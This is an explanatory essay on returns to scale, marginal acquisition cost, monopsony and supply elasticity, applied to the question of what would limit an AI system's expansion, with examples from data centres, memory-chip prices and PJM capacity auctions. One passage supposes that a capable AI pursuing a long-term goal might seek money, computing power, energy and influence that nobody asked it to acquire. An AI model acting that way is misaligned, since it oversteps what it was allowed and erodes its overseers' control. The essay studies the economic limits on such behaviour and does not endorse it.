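# Returns to scale and the cost of acquiring resources: what would limit an AI's expansion

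## Input bundles, returns to scale and acquisition cost

Returns to scale describe how an operation's output changes when all of its inputs grow in the same proportion. The term refers to quantities of inputs and output, not to what the inputs cost to obtain. An operation may double its output by doubling all of its inputs and still pay far more for the added inputs than for the original ones. Economists use this distinction to explain why firms stop growing. It also bears on what would stop or slow an AI system that tried to gather more and more resources, which is a question in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm.

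Suppose a company owns a data centre, a building full of computers, and builds an exact copy with the same chips, layout and power supply and an equally able staff. The copy costs more because chips and electricity have gone up in price since the company built the original. But it does as much work as the original, so two data centres do twice the work of one, and production has not become less efficient.

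Something close to this is happening now. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes a site in Wisconsin called Fairwater, where three buildings on 315 acres house hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and mentions several identical sites under construction elsewhere in the United States. One of these, in Atlanta, has the same architecture and design, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. On prices there is only a company-wide figure. In April 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors to expect roughly $190 billion of capital spending that year, about $25 billion of it due to higher component prices. At the old prices, then, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion, and the price rise added some 15 percent to the bill. The components themselves must have gone up by more than that, because the bill also covers buildings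 and land. (The headline figure later fell to about $175 billion, but CFO Dive traces the drop to an accounting change, so it is no sign of cheaper parts.)

### Doubling everything

An input bundle is a fixed mix of everything that one unit of an operation needs. For a data centre, that means chips, power, buildings, staff and permission to build and run it. *Returns to Scale, Homogeneous Functions, and Euler's Theorem*, a textbook chapter on farm economics, gives the example of a farm with 100 acres, one worker and one tractor. To double its scale, the farmer needs twice as much management, another 100 acres, another tractor and another worker with exactly the same skills. Economists wouldn't count buying only the land as a change in scale, because the other inputs stay the same.

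A production function is a rule that gives the output an operation can get from any list of inputs. Write x for the list, f(x) for the output and λ for the factor that multiplies every input. An operation has constant returns to scale if

f(λx) = λf(x)

for any positive λ. Twice the inputs give exactly twice the output, and ten times the inputs give ten times the output. If output grows by more than the factor λ when λ is above one, returns are increasing; if it grows by less, they are decreasing.

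A simple case with two inputs is f = A√(x₁x₂), where A is a constant. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling only one raises output by just 41 percent. So an operation can have constant returns to scale even though each input, increased alone, adds less and less output. HET Website's *Returns to Scale* warns against confusing these two facts. People who say that "more chips bring diminishing returns" are usually imagining more chips with the same power supply and the same staff.

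If an operator can set up an exact copy of a process, and the copy does not interfere with the original, then doubling the inputs can at least double the output. Returns to scale should therefore be at least constant, and they might be increasing if a better arrangement is possible at the larger size.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans set out this argument in 1957. Supply Side Liberal's *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, a blog post by the economist Miles Kimball, argues that every apparent case of decreasing returns has a more accurate description, most often that one of the inputs was not doubled. For example, a firm that grows too large for its boss to keep track of everything has doubled its workers and machines but still has one boss. HET Website treats fishing in the same way. If the number of boats in the North Sea doubles, each boat catches fewer fish because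 there is still only one North Sea.

Gluschenko (2025), in *Beyond homogeneous production functions*, regards decreasing returns as normal for a competitive firm. In his example, a plant needs 25 units of labour and 25 of capital before it can produce anything. As output grows, these initial inputs are spread over more units, so the cost per unit falls until output reaches 54.5, then rises. The arithmetic is right, but the rise applies only to a single plant. At Gluschenko's prices, an owner who wants 109 units can produce them in one plant at about 229 per unit, or in two plants at about 218. The economist Thayer Watkins argues more generally that a firm that can choose its number of plants will usually have constant returns even if each plant does not.

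*Replication and Returns to Scale in Production* (Jensen, 2014) raises the more careful reservation that copying produces only whole copies. It shows what happens at two or three times the original size but not at 2.4 times, so copying alone does not give the smooth function that economists usually draw. Jensen shows that profit-seeking firms can still arrive at such a function, provided each process has a most efficient intensity.

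The gaps between possible sizes are small for an operation made of many similar units. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a Texas site of eight buildings and estimates that each has 103 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing capacity of about 127,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An operator of such a site can expand one building at a time, adding an eighth of the site's capacity with each. The figures illustrate copying but don't test it, because Epoch AI applies the same estimate to every building.

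The copying argument is strong but a little too flexible, because its defenders can answer objections by adding to the list of inputs. Patrick Julius, a reader of Supply Side Liberal, suggested that the last input on the list is planets, since copying the whole Earth would surely double output, but added that more planets might be hard to obtain.

### What it takes to get the next bundle

Acquisition cost is everything an agent gives up to obtain inputs. An agent is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. The price is often the largest part of the cost, but the term also covers effort, the risk of losing what the agent already has, and the reactions the acquisition provokes. For example, a burglar who steals a laptop pays nothing for it but spends effort and risks arrest.

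Marginal acquisition cost is how much that total rises when the buyer obtains one more bundle. It can exceed the price of that bundle, because a large order may raise the price of everything else the buyer has yet to pay for.

Kimball, on Supply Side Liberal, grants that a firm may be so large that its growth raises the prices of its inputs, and that this may limit its size. But returns to scale are defined over quantities, so this limit comes from the market for inputs and does not change the production function. Gluschenko, who disagrees with Kimball about much else, likewise holds that constant returns imply a constant cost per unit only if input prices do not change.

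Suppose that each bundle costs V and yields k units of output, however many bundles there are. Then y units of output need y/k bundles and cost Vy/k, or V/k per unit. The cost per unit stays the same if V does, but it rises if V rises with the number of bundles, even though k is constant.

### Three curves and a stopping rule

Ordinary talk of "diseconomies" runs several things together. The farm economics chapter, *Returns to Scale, Homogeneous Functions, and Euler's Theorem*, lists the troubles that may come with a larger farm under the single heading of diseconomies of size. The farmer's attention gets spread too thin. The farm may grow so large that its own purchases affect what it pays for inputs. And it may no longer be able to sell all it grows at the going price. These are quite different troubles, and each belongs to a different curve:

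- output per bundle, meaning how much more the operation produces when it adds a bundle;
- the value of that output, meaning how much the additional product advances the agent's goal;
- marginal acquisition cost, meaning what the agent gives up to get the bundle.

The next bundle is worth the output it adds multiplied by the value of that output, so an agent should expand until the next bundle costs as much as it is worth. This applies the textbook rule for a competitive firm to buying inputs. Gluschenko states the rule for output, where the firm produces until marginal cost equals the selling price. The agent doesn't need to care about money. A charity or a chess program can follow the rule as long as it measures cost and worth in the same units, such as progress toward its goal. The cost of a bundle is then the progress the same effort would have made if used elsewhere.

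Suppose each bundle supplies 100 hours of computing a day, each hour is worth $1 to the agent, and each bundle costs $60 a day. If these figures hold no matter how many bundles the agent has, it gains $40 a day from each new one and never has a reason to stop acquiring them. The next examples change one of these assumptions at a time.

Suppose that only the cost changes. The first bundle adds $60 to the daily total, the second adds $70, and each later bundle adds $10 more than the one before. Expansion ends at the fifth bundle, which adds $100, exactly what it is worth, although its machines work as well as those in the first. The operation as a whole then produces $500 of value for $400 of cost, so predicting growth from averages alone would wrongly suggest further expansion. Rising cost does not end expansion as long as the next bundle is worth more than it costs. In the quarter to June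 2026, Microsoft (2026) again reported higher component prices, spent $41 billion on capital, and added another gigawatt of capacity.

If instead the cost stays at $60 and the value falls, the agent stops expanding once an hour is worth less than 60 cents. This happens because it does the most useful jobs first and spends later hours on less useful ones. For some goals, more work eventually adds nothing. Kimball observes on Supply Side Liberal that a company needs to write the code for a given program only once, so writing the same code again is worth nothing to it. Kimball also notes that halving the time a job takes is different from doing twice as many jobs in the same time. An agent with one urgent task may therefore gain little from doubling its operation, even under perfect constant returns.

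Falling output per bundle can also stop the agent's expansion. If new bundles supply 90 hours, then 75, then 60, the agent stops when the $60 bundle supplies only 60 hours. This cannot happen under constant returns, so something outside the bundle must have stayed fixed, perhaps a network link that all the buildings share. The agent can add a share of the missing item to the bundle, which restores constant returns but makes the bundle more expensive. The obstacle then moves from the output curve to the cost curve. In the extreme case of the North Sea, one can say either that extra boats catch less or that a full bundle includes another North Sea, which nobody can supply at any price.

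The rule needs a qualification when marginal cost falls before it rises, as it can when suppliers discount bulk orders. The next bundle might then cost a small buyer more than it is worth, while the tenth would cost much less. So the agent should stop at the point where marginal cost exceeds a bundle's worth for good, and a buyer who can see far enough ahead may accept early losses to get there.

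### Why the question comes up for AI

Money, computing power, energy and influence help with almost any goal, from proving theorems to selling shoes. A capable AI system that pursued a goal over a long period might therefore seek more of them, even if the goal did not mention them and nobody had asked it to. Researchers dispute how far this reasoning applies to real systems. It concerns the value curve described above. If it is right, another bundle still has some value for most goals for a long time, but that value may fall below the bundle's cost.

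AI also has an unusual input bundle. The farmer who wanted to double the farm had to find another worker with exactly the same skills, which is hard. For an AI system, the equivalent of that worker is largely a file, which can be copied. Kimball, on Supply Side Liberal, treats writing software as a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many copies follow. Jensen notes that copying can even bring increasing returns when an input is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for others. A trained AI model is non-rival in this sense, since a company that opens another data centre can run the same model there without training it again.

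But each running copy needs chips and electricity, which are rival inputs because a chip busy with one job is not available for another. The Information reports record prices at the power auctions of PJM, a large American grid operator, and expects that data-centre developers will have to spend more. Even a large budget does not immediately secure enough chips and power. On the call where Hood announced the $190 billion, Microsoft said it expected to remain short of capacity at least through 2026.

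## How the cost of a bundle rises with the size of the buyer

A company that needs a few more chips can usually get them by offering slightly more than its rivals. But if a company already buys most of the world's chips, it has few rivals to outbid, so nearly all of its extra chips must come from new production. The two companies therefore face very different costs for the next chip, even if they run identical machines and get the same work out of each.

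### Returns to scale and economies of scale

Returns to scale concern quantities alone, whereas economies of scale are about money. An operation has them if its average cost, meaning total cost divided by output, falls as output grows, and it has diseconomies of scale if average cost rises. The two match only while input prices stay constant, as Gluschenko notes. (The farm economics chapter, *Returns to Scale, Homogeneous Functions, and Euler's Theorem*, speaks of economies of "size" when cost per unit falls.)

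When the price of a bundle is constant, returns to scale alone determine how average cost changes with output. The farm chapter gives an example in which X bundles yield X^0.9 units of output and every bundle costs $3. Producing y units takes about y^1.11 bundles, so the average cost per unit is about $3y^0.11. A tenfold rise in output therefore raises average cost by about 29 percent.

Now let the price of a bundle rise in proportion to X^(1/ε). Here ε is the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. Write n for the degree of returns to scale, so that multiplying all inputs by λ multiplies output by λⁿ, and n = 1 means constant returns. When output rises by one percent, average cost changes by approximately

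(1 + 1/ε)/n − 1 percent.

If ε is infinite, the price never moves and the expression becomes 1/n − 1, the constant-price result. If ε is finite, average cost rises whenever 1 + 1/ε is greater than n. An operation with increasing returns of n = 1.1 therefore has diseconomies of scale if the supply elasticity is below 10, and one with constant returns (n = 1) has them at any finite elasticity.

Increasing returns to scale in real industries are small. *Rising Marginal Costs, Rising Prices?* (Kariel and Savagar, 2024) estimates returns to scale for ten broad British industries, using survey data for 2008 to 2019. Seven of the ten estimates lie between 0.97 and 1.07. At 1.07, the figure for transport, storage and communication, average cost falls with size only if the supply elasticity of inputs is above about 14. These estimates are for whole industries and reveal little about any single firm,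 but they suggest that a modest rise in input prices is enough to cancel the gains from size.

Kariel and Savagar also compared changes in sales with changes in prices. Faster sales growth went with faster price rises where returns to scale were decreasing, but had almost no relation to price changes where returns were increasing. They explain this by the production function. When returns decrease, extra output costs more to produce, and firms pass the cost on. That may be part of the explanation, but four of the six estimates below one are within 3 percent of constant returns, and at 0.975 a 10 percent rise in output raises average cost by only a quarter of one percent. Growing industries may also bid up the prices of their inputs. Their model can't be used to test this, because its input prices do not depend on how much firms buy.

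### An old argument about rising costs

Economists fought over this question in the 1920s and 1930s. Opocher and Steedman (2006), in *The Industry Supply Curve*, trace the dispute and sum up its central idea in one equation. Let a be the list of input quantities that an industry needs per unit of product, and w the list of input prices. Under competition, the product's price p is just the bill for the inputs, p = a·w. When the industry's output Q grows, that bill can change in two ways:

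dp/dQ = a·(dw/dQ) + (da/dQ)·w.

The cost of a unit of product can change because input prices change or because each unit takes a different amount of input. Jacob Viner, whose 1931 article on cost curves became a standard reference, called a cost increase caused by higher input prices a pecuniary diseconomy and one caused by greater input quantities a technological diseconomy. He could find few convincing examples of technological diseconomies. The best was an industry that hauls its own goods and clogs the roads as it expands. He considered pecuniary diseconomies "of indisputable practical importance", since an industry that buys more labour and materials tends to raise their prices.

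Arthur Pigou had gone further in 1928. He argued that, prices aside, a larger industry can still use every arrangement open to a smaller one, so the second term cannot be positive. This is the copying argument for constant returns, applied to an industry instead of a data centre, and it has the same weakness, because the roads must be copied too. If the argument holds, only input prices can make costs rise.

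Piero Sraffa also found a difficulty with input prices. If an industry uses only a small part of the supply of an input, it can expand by drawing a little more away from other users, and the price hardly moves. If it uses a large part, its expansion raises the price for every other industry that uses the input too, and an economist can no longer study the one industry while holding the rest of the economy fixed. Sraffa concluded in 1926 that economists should treat costs as constant for most goods.

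When costs are constant, a competitive firm with constant returns has no definite size, because at the going price it breaks even at any output. Aslanbeigui and Naples (1997), in *Scissors or Horizon*, recount that this troubled Viner. George Stigler later restored a definite size, in part by appealing to changes in input prices.

Sraffa's difficulty is serious for a theorist who wants to draw a supply curve for nails without accounting for changes in the rest of the economy, but it matters much less for a single agent that keeps expanding. The agent starts in Sraffa's first situation and, if it grows enough, ends up in the second.

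It also differs from Viner's industry, which consists of many firms that are each too small to affect prices. Joan Robinson's *Monopsony* (1969), a chapter first published in 1933, supplied the theory for one large buyer. It starts from the principle that a buyer keeps buying a good until its marginal utility equals its marginal cost. Marginal cost equals the price if the buyer is one of many, or if producers can supply more at an unchanged price. When neither condition holds, marginal cost differs from the price.

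### Marginal acquisition cost

Suppose a buyer takes q units of an input each year and pays the same price p for all of them, so that the yearly bill is pq. Buying more adds to the bill twice over. The buyer pays for the new units and, if the price goes up, also pays more for the units it was buying anyway. Differentiating pq gives

marginal acquisition cost = p + q·(dp/dq) = p(1 + 1/ε),

where ε is now the elasticity of supply to this buyer. The term p/ε is the price effect.

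For example, suppose purchases rise from 1,000 to 1,100 units and the price rises from 100 to 110. The bill rises from 100,000 to 121,000, so the hundred extra units cost 21,000, or 210 each, even though the price never exceeded 110. The new units account for 11,000 of this, and the higher price on the original thousand accounts for the other 10,000. This is consistent with the formula. Quantity and price both rose by ten percent, so the elasticity is 1 and marginal cost is twice the price, which is 200 at the start of the step and 220 at the end.

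Marginal cost is 1.1 times the price at an elasticity of 10, three times at 0.5, and eleven times at 0.1.

Blair and Harrison (1991), in *Antitrust Policy and Monopsony*, use the same reasoning to argue against inferring low costs from the low prices a large buyer pays. A single buyer's marginal cost lies above the supply curve, so it buys less than competing buyers would and pays a lower price. In *Balmoral Cinema v. Allied Artists Pictures* (1989), cinemas had agreed not to bid against each other for films, and an American appeals court suggested that cheaper films might mean cheaper tickets. Blair and Harrison reply that firms set their prices by marginal cost, which the agreement does not lower.

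The mistake is just as easy to make about an agent trying to expand. At an elasticity of 0.5, the only buyer of an input may have no reason to buy more even when the input sells for a third of what another unit is worth to that buyer. An observer who looked only at the price would expect the agent to grow much more.

A buyer can also be large in one market and small in another. Blair and Harrison imagine a textile mill in an isolated North Carolina town that is small in the textile trade but has power over local wages. Marginal acquisition cost depends on the buyer's size in each market where it buys, so total wealth or total output is a poor guide to it.

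The formula depends on the buyer paying for all its units again each year at the current price. This is true of electricity but less true of chips, because a company that bought a thousand chips last year does not pay more for them when the price rises this year. It can buy another hundred at 110 each and spend only 11,000. The price effect returns when the company has to replace worn-out chips, or when a single order is large enough to raise the price of every chip in it.

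The formula p(1 + 1/ε) describes classical monopsony power, which *Mergers that Harm Sellers* (Hemphill and Rose, 2018) distinguishes from bargaining leverage. A buyer with leverage gets a lower price because the seller has no good alternative, and it need not buy less to get it. Some sellers have power of their own and charge well above their costs. According to *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* (Demirer and Rubens, 2025), which side's power distorts the market depends mainly on how elastic upstream supply is compared with downstream demand. The formula is therefore a rough guide at best when one or two firms make most of an input.

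### What other buyers leave

Few buyers have a market to themselves. The residual supply for one buyer is the amount left at each price after all the other buyers have bought what they want. It rises with the price because producers make more and other buyers buy less.

Let S be total supply, D the amount that the other buyers take, and R = S − D the residual supply. If the price rises by one percent, S rises by ε percent and D falls by η percent, where ε is now the elasticity of market supply and η is the elasticity of the others' demand, ignoring its minus sign. The residual therefore grows by εS + ηD hundredths of a unit. A buyer with market share s has R = sS, which leaves D = (1 − s)S for everyone else. Dividing the growth by R gives

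residual supply elasticity = (ε + (1 − s)η)/s.

The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner made the corresponding formula for a dominant seller well known. *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy*, a Stanford working paper from SIEPR, describes buyer power as the mirror image of monopoly, so the formula can be reversed to apply to a dominant buyer.

Suppose that ε and η are both 0.5, which makes supply fairly steep and the other buyers fairly stubborn:

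| Buyer's share of the market | Residual supply elasticity | Marginal cost as a multiple of price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 3.00 |

The market is the same in every row, but a buyer with one percent of it can ignore its own effect on the price, while a buyer with all of it effectively pays triple the price for the next unit.

A buyer's experience while small is therefore a bad guide to the prices it will face when large. Suppose a buyer begins with one percent of this market at a price of 100, and the two elasticities stay at 0.5 throughout. If it doubles its purchases, the price rises to 101. At ten times the original amount, the price is about 109. At a hundred times, the buyer has 62 percent of the market and the price is 260. At a thousand times, the price is around 10,200, whereas the buyer would have expected 107 if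 it had assumed that its early elasticity of 99.5 would last.

This is because a small buyer can take supply from other buyers, and that source runs out as the buyer grows. At a one percent share, about half of each extra unit comes from new production and half from other buyers, who buy less as the price rises. At a 50 percent share, only a third comes from other buyers. A sole buyer depends entirely on producers. In the example, a thousandfold expansion takes the buyer's demand to ten times what the whole market originally produced. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, producers will make that much only if the price rises to a hundred times its original level.

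These figures illustrate the formula and do not describe any actual market. Elasticities differ between inputs such as memory chips and electricity, and they are generally higher when producers have years to respond. Other buyers may also not reduce their purchases as the price rises. If η is zero instead of 0.5, the residual elasticity at a 50 percent share falls from 1.5 to 1, and marginal cost is twice the price.

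### Where expansion stops

With a supply curve in hand, one can work out the size at which the next bundle costs as much as it is worth. Suppose that every bundle is worth v to the agent, and that an agent with k bundles pays ck^(1/ε) for each, where c is a constant. Marginal acquisition cost is (1 + 1/ε) times that price. Setting it equal to v and solving for k gives

k = [v / (c(1 + 1/ε))]^ε.

If ε is 0.5 and c is 1, the price is k² and the marginal cost is 3k². An agent that values each bundle at 300 buys 10 bundles and pays 100 for each. If the agent could get ten times as much value from every bundle, perhaps through better software, it would buy about 32 bundles and pay 1,000 for each. Its size would increase 3.2 times and its spending 32 times. If ε were 2, the same tenfold improvement would multiply its size by 100.

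Rising input prices therefore give a constant-returns operation a definite size, which Viner was missing, but not a maximum size. As long as v keeps rising, so does k, though slowly if the elasticity is low. Whether such a cost curve stops an agent from growing depends on how much more the agent can learn to do with each bundle.

Each further bundle may also be worth less than the last. Suppose the k-th bundle is worth vk^(−δ), where a larger δ means a faster fall. The exponent in the solution then changes from ε to 1/(1/ε + δ). With δ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in v multiplies the agent's size by 10 instead of 100 when ε is 2, but by 2.5 instead of 3.2 when ε is 0.5. Falling value therefore restrains an agent much more when supply is elastic than when it is steep, because steeply rising costs already limit the agent's growth.

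All of this assumes a single agent that accounts for its own effect on the price. If an operation has many branches that buy separately, and each treats the price as given, they will keep buying until the price reaches v. At an elasticity of 0.5, they end up with about 1.7 times as many bundles as a central purchasing office would have bought, but no net gain, because every bundle costs what it is worth. Anyone predicting how far an operation will expand therefore needs to know whether it buys centrally.

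A constant ε is also a simplification, since the residual elasticity falls as the buyer's share grows. In the earlier example, the buyer has one percent of a market in which both elasticities are 0.5. If it is at its stopping point and a bundle becomes ten times as valuable to it, it expands about 164 times and takes 78 percent of the market. If a bundle then becomes ten times as valuable again, the buyer expands only 3.5 times, even though nothing about its production has changed between the two steps. Someone who saw only the first step might well call it explosive growth and expect it to continue.

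### The steepest input

Each input in a bundle has its own supply curve. If the proportions are fixed, buying ten times as many bundles requires ten times as much of every input, including the one that is hardest to get.

Suppose a bundle consists of power and machines. At the operation's starting size, the power in one bundle costs $20 and the machines cost $80. Let the supply elasticity to this buyer be 0.5 for power and 2 for machines. (The figures are invented.) The price of power then rises with the square of the number of bundles, while the price of machines rises with its square root:

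| Size (start = 1) | Power per bundle | Machines per bundle | Price of a bundle | Power's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $80 | $100 | 20% |
| 2 | $80 | $113 | $193 | 41% |
| 4 | $320 | $160 | $480 | 67% |
| 10 | $2,000 | $253 | $2,253 | 89% |

At the start, power looks like a minor expense. By the time the operation has grown tenfold, power makes up almost the entire cost of a bundle, and power alone costs twenty times the bundle's original price.

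The inverse of the bundle's supply elasticity is the average of the inputs' inverse elasticities, weighted by their shares of cost. At the starting size this gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the elasticity is 1.25. At ten times that size the elasticity is about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 for power alone. The cost shares stay constant only when all the inputs have the same elasticity. An essay on the elasticity of supply in *Economic essays* considers this case for two inputs and notes that an equal rise in payment then increases the supply of both by the same proportion.

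Opocher and Steedman quote a 1941 article in which Robinson argues that when demand shifts toward one product, total demand rises for the factors used in more than average proportions to make it and falls for those used in less than average proportions. Viner made the same point in 1950 with the example of cloth. As the cloth industry grows, other industries shrink and release workers, land and equipment, but not in the mix that cloth makers need. The inputs that cloth makers use heavily become more expensive, and the others become cheaper. By this reasoning, an expanding agent should expect the steepest price rises for inputs that it uses far more intensively than the rest of the economy does. It can get a general input, such as office space, from almost any industry that contracts.

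Robinson also asked what a rise in cost should be measured in. If some prices rise and others fall, whether a product's cost has gone up may depend on which good one uses as the measure. Opocher and Steedman object that nobody has shown that the usual conclusions hold under a different measure. This is a real gap for an industry supply curve. An agent with a definite goal is in a better position, because it can measure every cost by how much progress toward that goal it gives up.

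Assuming fixed proportions also makes the problem look somewhat worse than it usually is. As power becomes expensive, an operator will pay more for machines that use less of it, and Viner expected growing industries to economise on their scarce inputs in this way. Substitution slows the rise in power's share, but it does not remove the problem unless the operator can do without power altogether.

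### Rents and real resources

In the example where the extra hundred units cost 21,000, 10,000 of that went to the sellers of the original thousand units, who supplied no more than before. Economists call such payments rents, meaning whatever a seller gets above the least it would have accepted. Blair and Harrison call the total of these gains in a market producer surplus.

Sellers also earn some rent on the new units. If the supply curve is a straight line from 100 to 110, they would have accepted 105 for the average new unit, or 10,500 in all, but they received 11,000. Half of the full 21,000 therefore pays for real resources, such as labour, materials and worn-out equipment, and half is rent. With the supply curves used here, rents make up 1/(1 + ε) of everything the buyer spends, which is a third at an elasticity of 2 and two thirds at 0.5.

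The real resources used in an expansion include inputs that other people would otherwise have used. When a growing buyer outbids a hospital for electricity, the power plant may burn no more fuel than before, but the hospital goes without. In 1928, Joseph Schumpeter described the rising cost of expansion as the result of withdrawing inputs from increasingly important uses elsewhere.

The buyer has to pay in either case, so rents and real resources count equally in determining when it stops buying. They differ for everyone else, because resources are gone once used, whereas the sellers still have the rent and may spend it on new factories or anything else. The buyer's reluctance to pay rent also causes waste. Blair and Harrison point out that a single buyer turns down units that are worth more to it than they would cost society to produce, only because buying them would raise the price of the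 rest.

A buyer that owned all of its suppliers would pay the rent to itself. Its marginal acquisition cost would then be the cost of producing one more unit, which is the price on the supply curve without the price effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, this cuts marginal cost at any given size to a third and raises the stopping size by about 73 percent. But the buyer would first have to acquire the suppliers, whose owners would want to be paid for the rents they give up.

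## Two steep supply curves: memory chips and electricity

The elasticities in the examples above are invented. Memory chips and electricity, two markets in which AI companies buy heavily, give some idea of real ones. In both, demand from data centres grew faster than supply in 2025 and 2026, and prices rose severalfold.

### How much the price of memory rose

Computers hold the data they are working on in DRAM chips and store files in NAND flash chips. AI data centres need large amounts of both. The market research firm Counterpoint Research put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369 percent more than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits of capacity, grew only about 4 percent.

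The growth rates for revenue and shipments cover different periods, so dividing 4.69 by 1.04 does not show that the average price rose to 4.5 times its old level. The revenue figure is growth over a year earlier. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体, in *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), gives the 4 percent rise in shipments as growth over the previous quarter. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) also gives it as growth during the quarter.

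Counterpoint Research's *memory price tracker january 2026* (2026) projected that DRAM production would grow 24 percent in 2026. If shipments grew by that much in the year to the third quarter, the average price rose to about 3.8 times its level a year earlier, or 4.3 times if they grew by only 10 percent. Some products' prices rose more. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, the contract price of one common memory chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

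The figures for flash memory are easier to use because revenue and shipments cover the same year. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that revenue rose around 400 percent and shipments rose 14 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.4 times as high as a year before.

### Why this is not an elasticity

Elasticities for changes this large are best calculated with logarithms. For flash memory over the year, ln 1.14 / ln 4.4 gives about 0.09. For DRAM, the projected 24 percent increase gives 0.16. The mismatched 4 percent figure would have given 0.03, making supply look about a sixth as responsive.

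None of these figures is a clean measure of elasticity, as the flash memory data show. Choi reports that in the third quarter alone, shipments grew 6 percent and the average price rose about 16 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Producers can normally respond more to a price rise over a year than over three months, so the yearly ratio should be higher, but it is less than a fourth of the three-month ratio.

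An elasticity should count only the supply added because of the higher price, but supply also grows for other reasons over a year. Memory makers learn to fit more bits on a chip, and factories begun long before the price rise start production. Some of the 14 percent would have been added at the old price, and excluding it would make the elasticity even lower than 0.09.

The makers may also be holding supply back. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together took 88 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, and sellers with that large a share sometimes earn more by selling less. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This seems to conflict with the forecast of another research firm, TrendForce,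 which expects shipments to keep growing as makers add capacity. If Han's sources are right, the low ratio partly reflects sellers' choices, and the market has no supply curve in the textbook sense.

A change in the average price of memory can partly reflect a change in which products are sold. SK hynix's average flash price rose by a little over 20 percent in the third quarter while it shipped about as many bits as before, but some of that rise came from selling more of the expensive drives that data centres use. The average is even less informative for DRAM, because it combines products whose prices moved in opposite directions. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that in the second quarter the price of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits next to AI processors, was lower than a year earlier, while the price of ordinary DRAM was rising sharply.

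These figures show that over a year or so, the price per bit roughly quadrupled while buyers as a group got only modestly more memory. They don't give a value of ε for the marginal acquisition cost formula. Buyers may have to wait to get much more memory, since Le Monde Informatique expects production capacity to stay tight until 2028.

### The buyers who gave way

If production grows slowly and one group of buyers takes much more, other buyers must take less. In memory, the buyers who took less were mainly the makers of phones and personal computers. Shipments of both products fell by about 20 percent, according to TechRadar. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* notes that high costs also led buyers to switch to modules with less capacity, so these makers' use of memory probably fell further than their shipments.

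Counterpoint Research found that by January 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and the Chinese maker CXMT were also shifting production to memory for servers, and older types of memory for cheaper devices were becoming scarce. By the summer, higher memory costs had raised consumer prices. Counterpoint Research's *memory price tracker july 2026* (2026) lists price rises for Apple products, games consoles and entry-level smartphones, and reports that smaller vendors were cutting their sales targets.

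Samsung both makes memory chips and uses them in its phones. It made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter, while its phone business made a loss. Samsung's memory production did not protect the phone business, presumably because every chip that goes into a Samsung phone is one that Samsung can't sell to a data centre.

The companies that were expanding paid more too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending rises 98 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the second. If spending in 2025 is set at 100, it reaches 198 in 2026, with 93 for memory and 105 for everything else. In 2027 it reaches 297, with 202 for memory and 95 for everything else. If TrendForce is right, the cloud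 companies will spend 50 percent more in 2027 than in 2026 but have about 9 percent less left for buildings, processors, networks and everything else besides memory. Memory's share grows as power's did in the two-input example, where the input with the steeper supply curve came to dominate the cost of a bundle.

### How PJM buys capacity

PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, pays power plants for electricity and, separately, for capacity, which is a promise to be available when the grid needs power. A plant that sells capacity receives a fixed daily amount per megawatt for a year starting in June, whether or not it runs. Large customers can also sell capacity by agreeing to cut their use on request.

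PJM sets its capacity target by forecasting the year's highest demand and adding a reserve, large enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. It then holds an auction in which sellers offer megawatts at prices they choose, though PJM limits the prices existing plants can offer to keep them from abusing their market power. PJM counts only part of each plant's capacity, depending on how much the grid can rely on that plant. It accepts the cheapest offers first, subject to the limits of its power lines, until the offers meet a demand curve it drew in advance. Every accepted seller in an area gets the same price. Utilities collect the money from their customers.

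This is close to a supply curve that one can observe, since sellers write down how much they will provide and at what price. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the following results:

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Megawatts bought | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 147,479 | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 135,684 | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 134,205 | 16.1 |
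| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 134,478 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 138,318 | 16.4 |

The price rose more than ninefold in a single auction, and the quantity fell. Part of the recorded fall came from a change in how PJM rated plants for 2025/26. Little of the later rise in quantity came from new plants. PJM reports that it bought 3,733 megawatts more through the auction for 2028/29 than in the one before, and attributes this mainly to higher ratings and to plants that had stayed out of the previous auction. New plants and expansions of old ones supplied 525 megawatts, less than the year before. Over the same period, the amount PJM needed rose by 3,613 megawatts.

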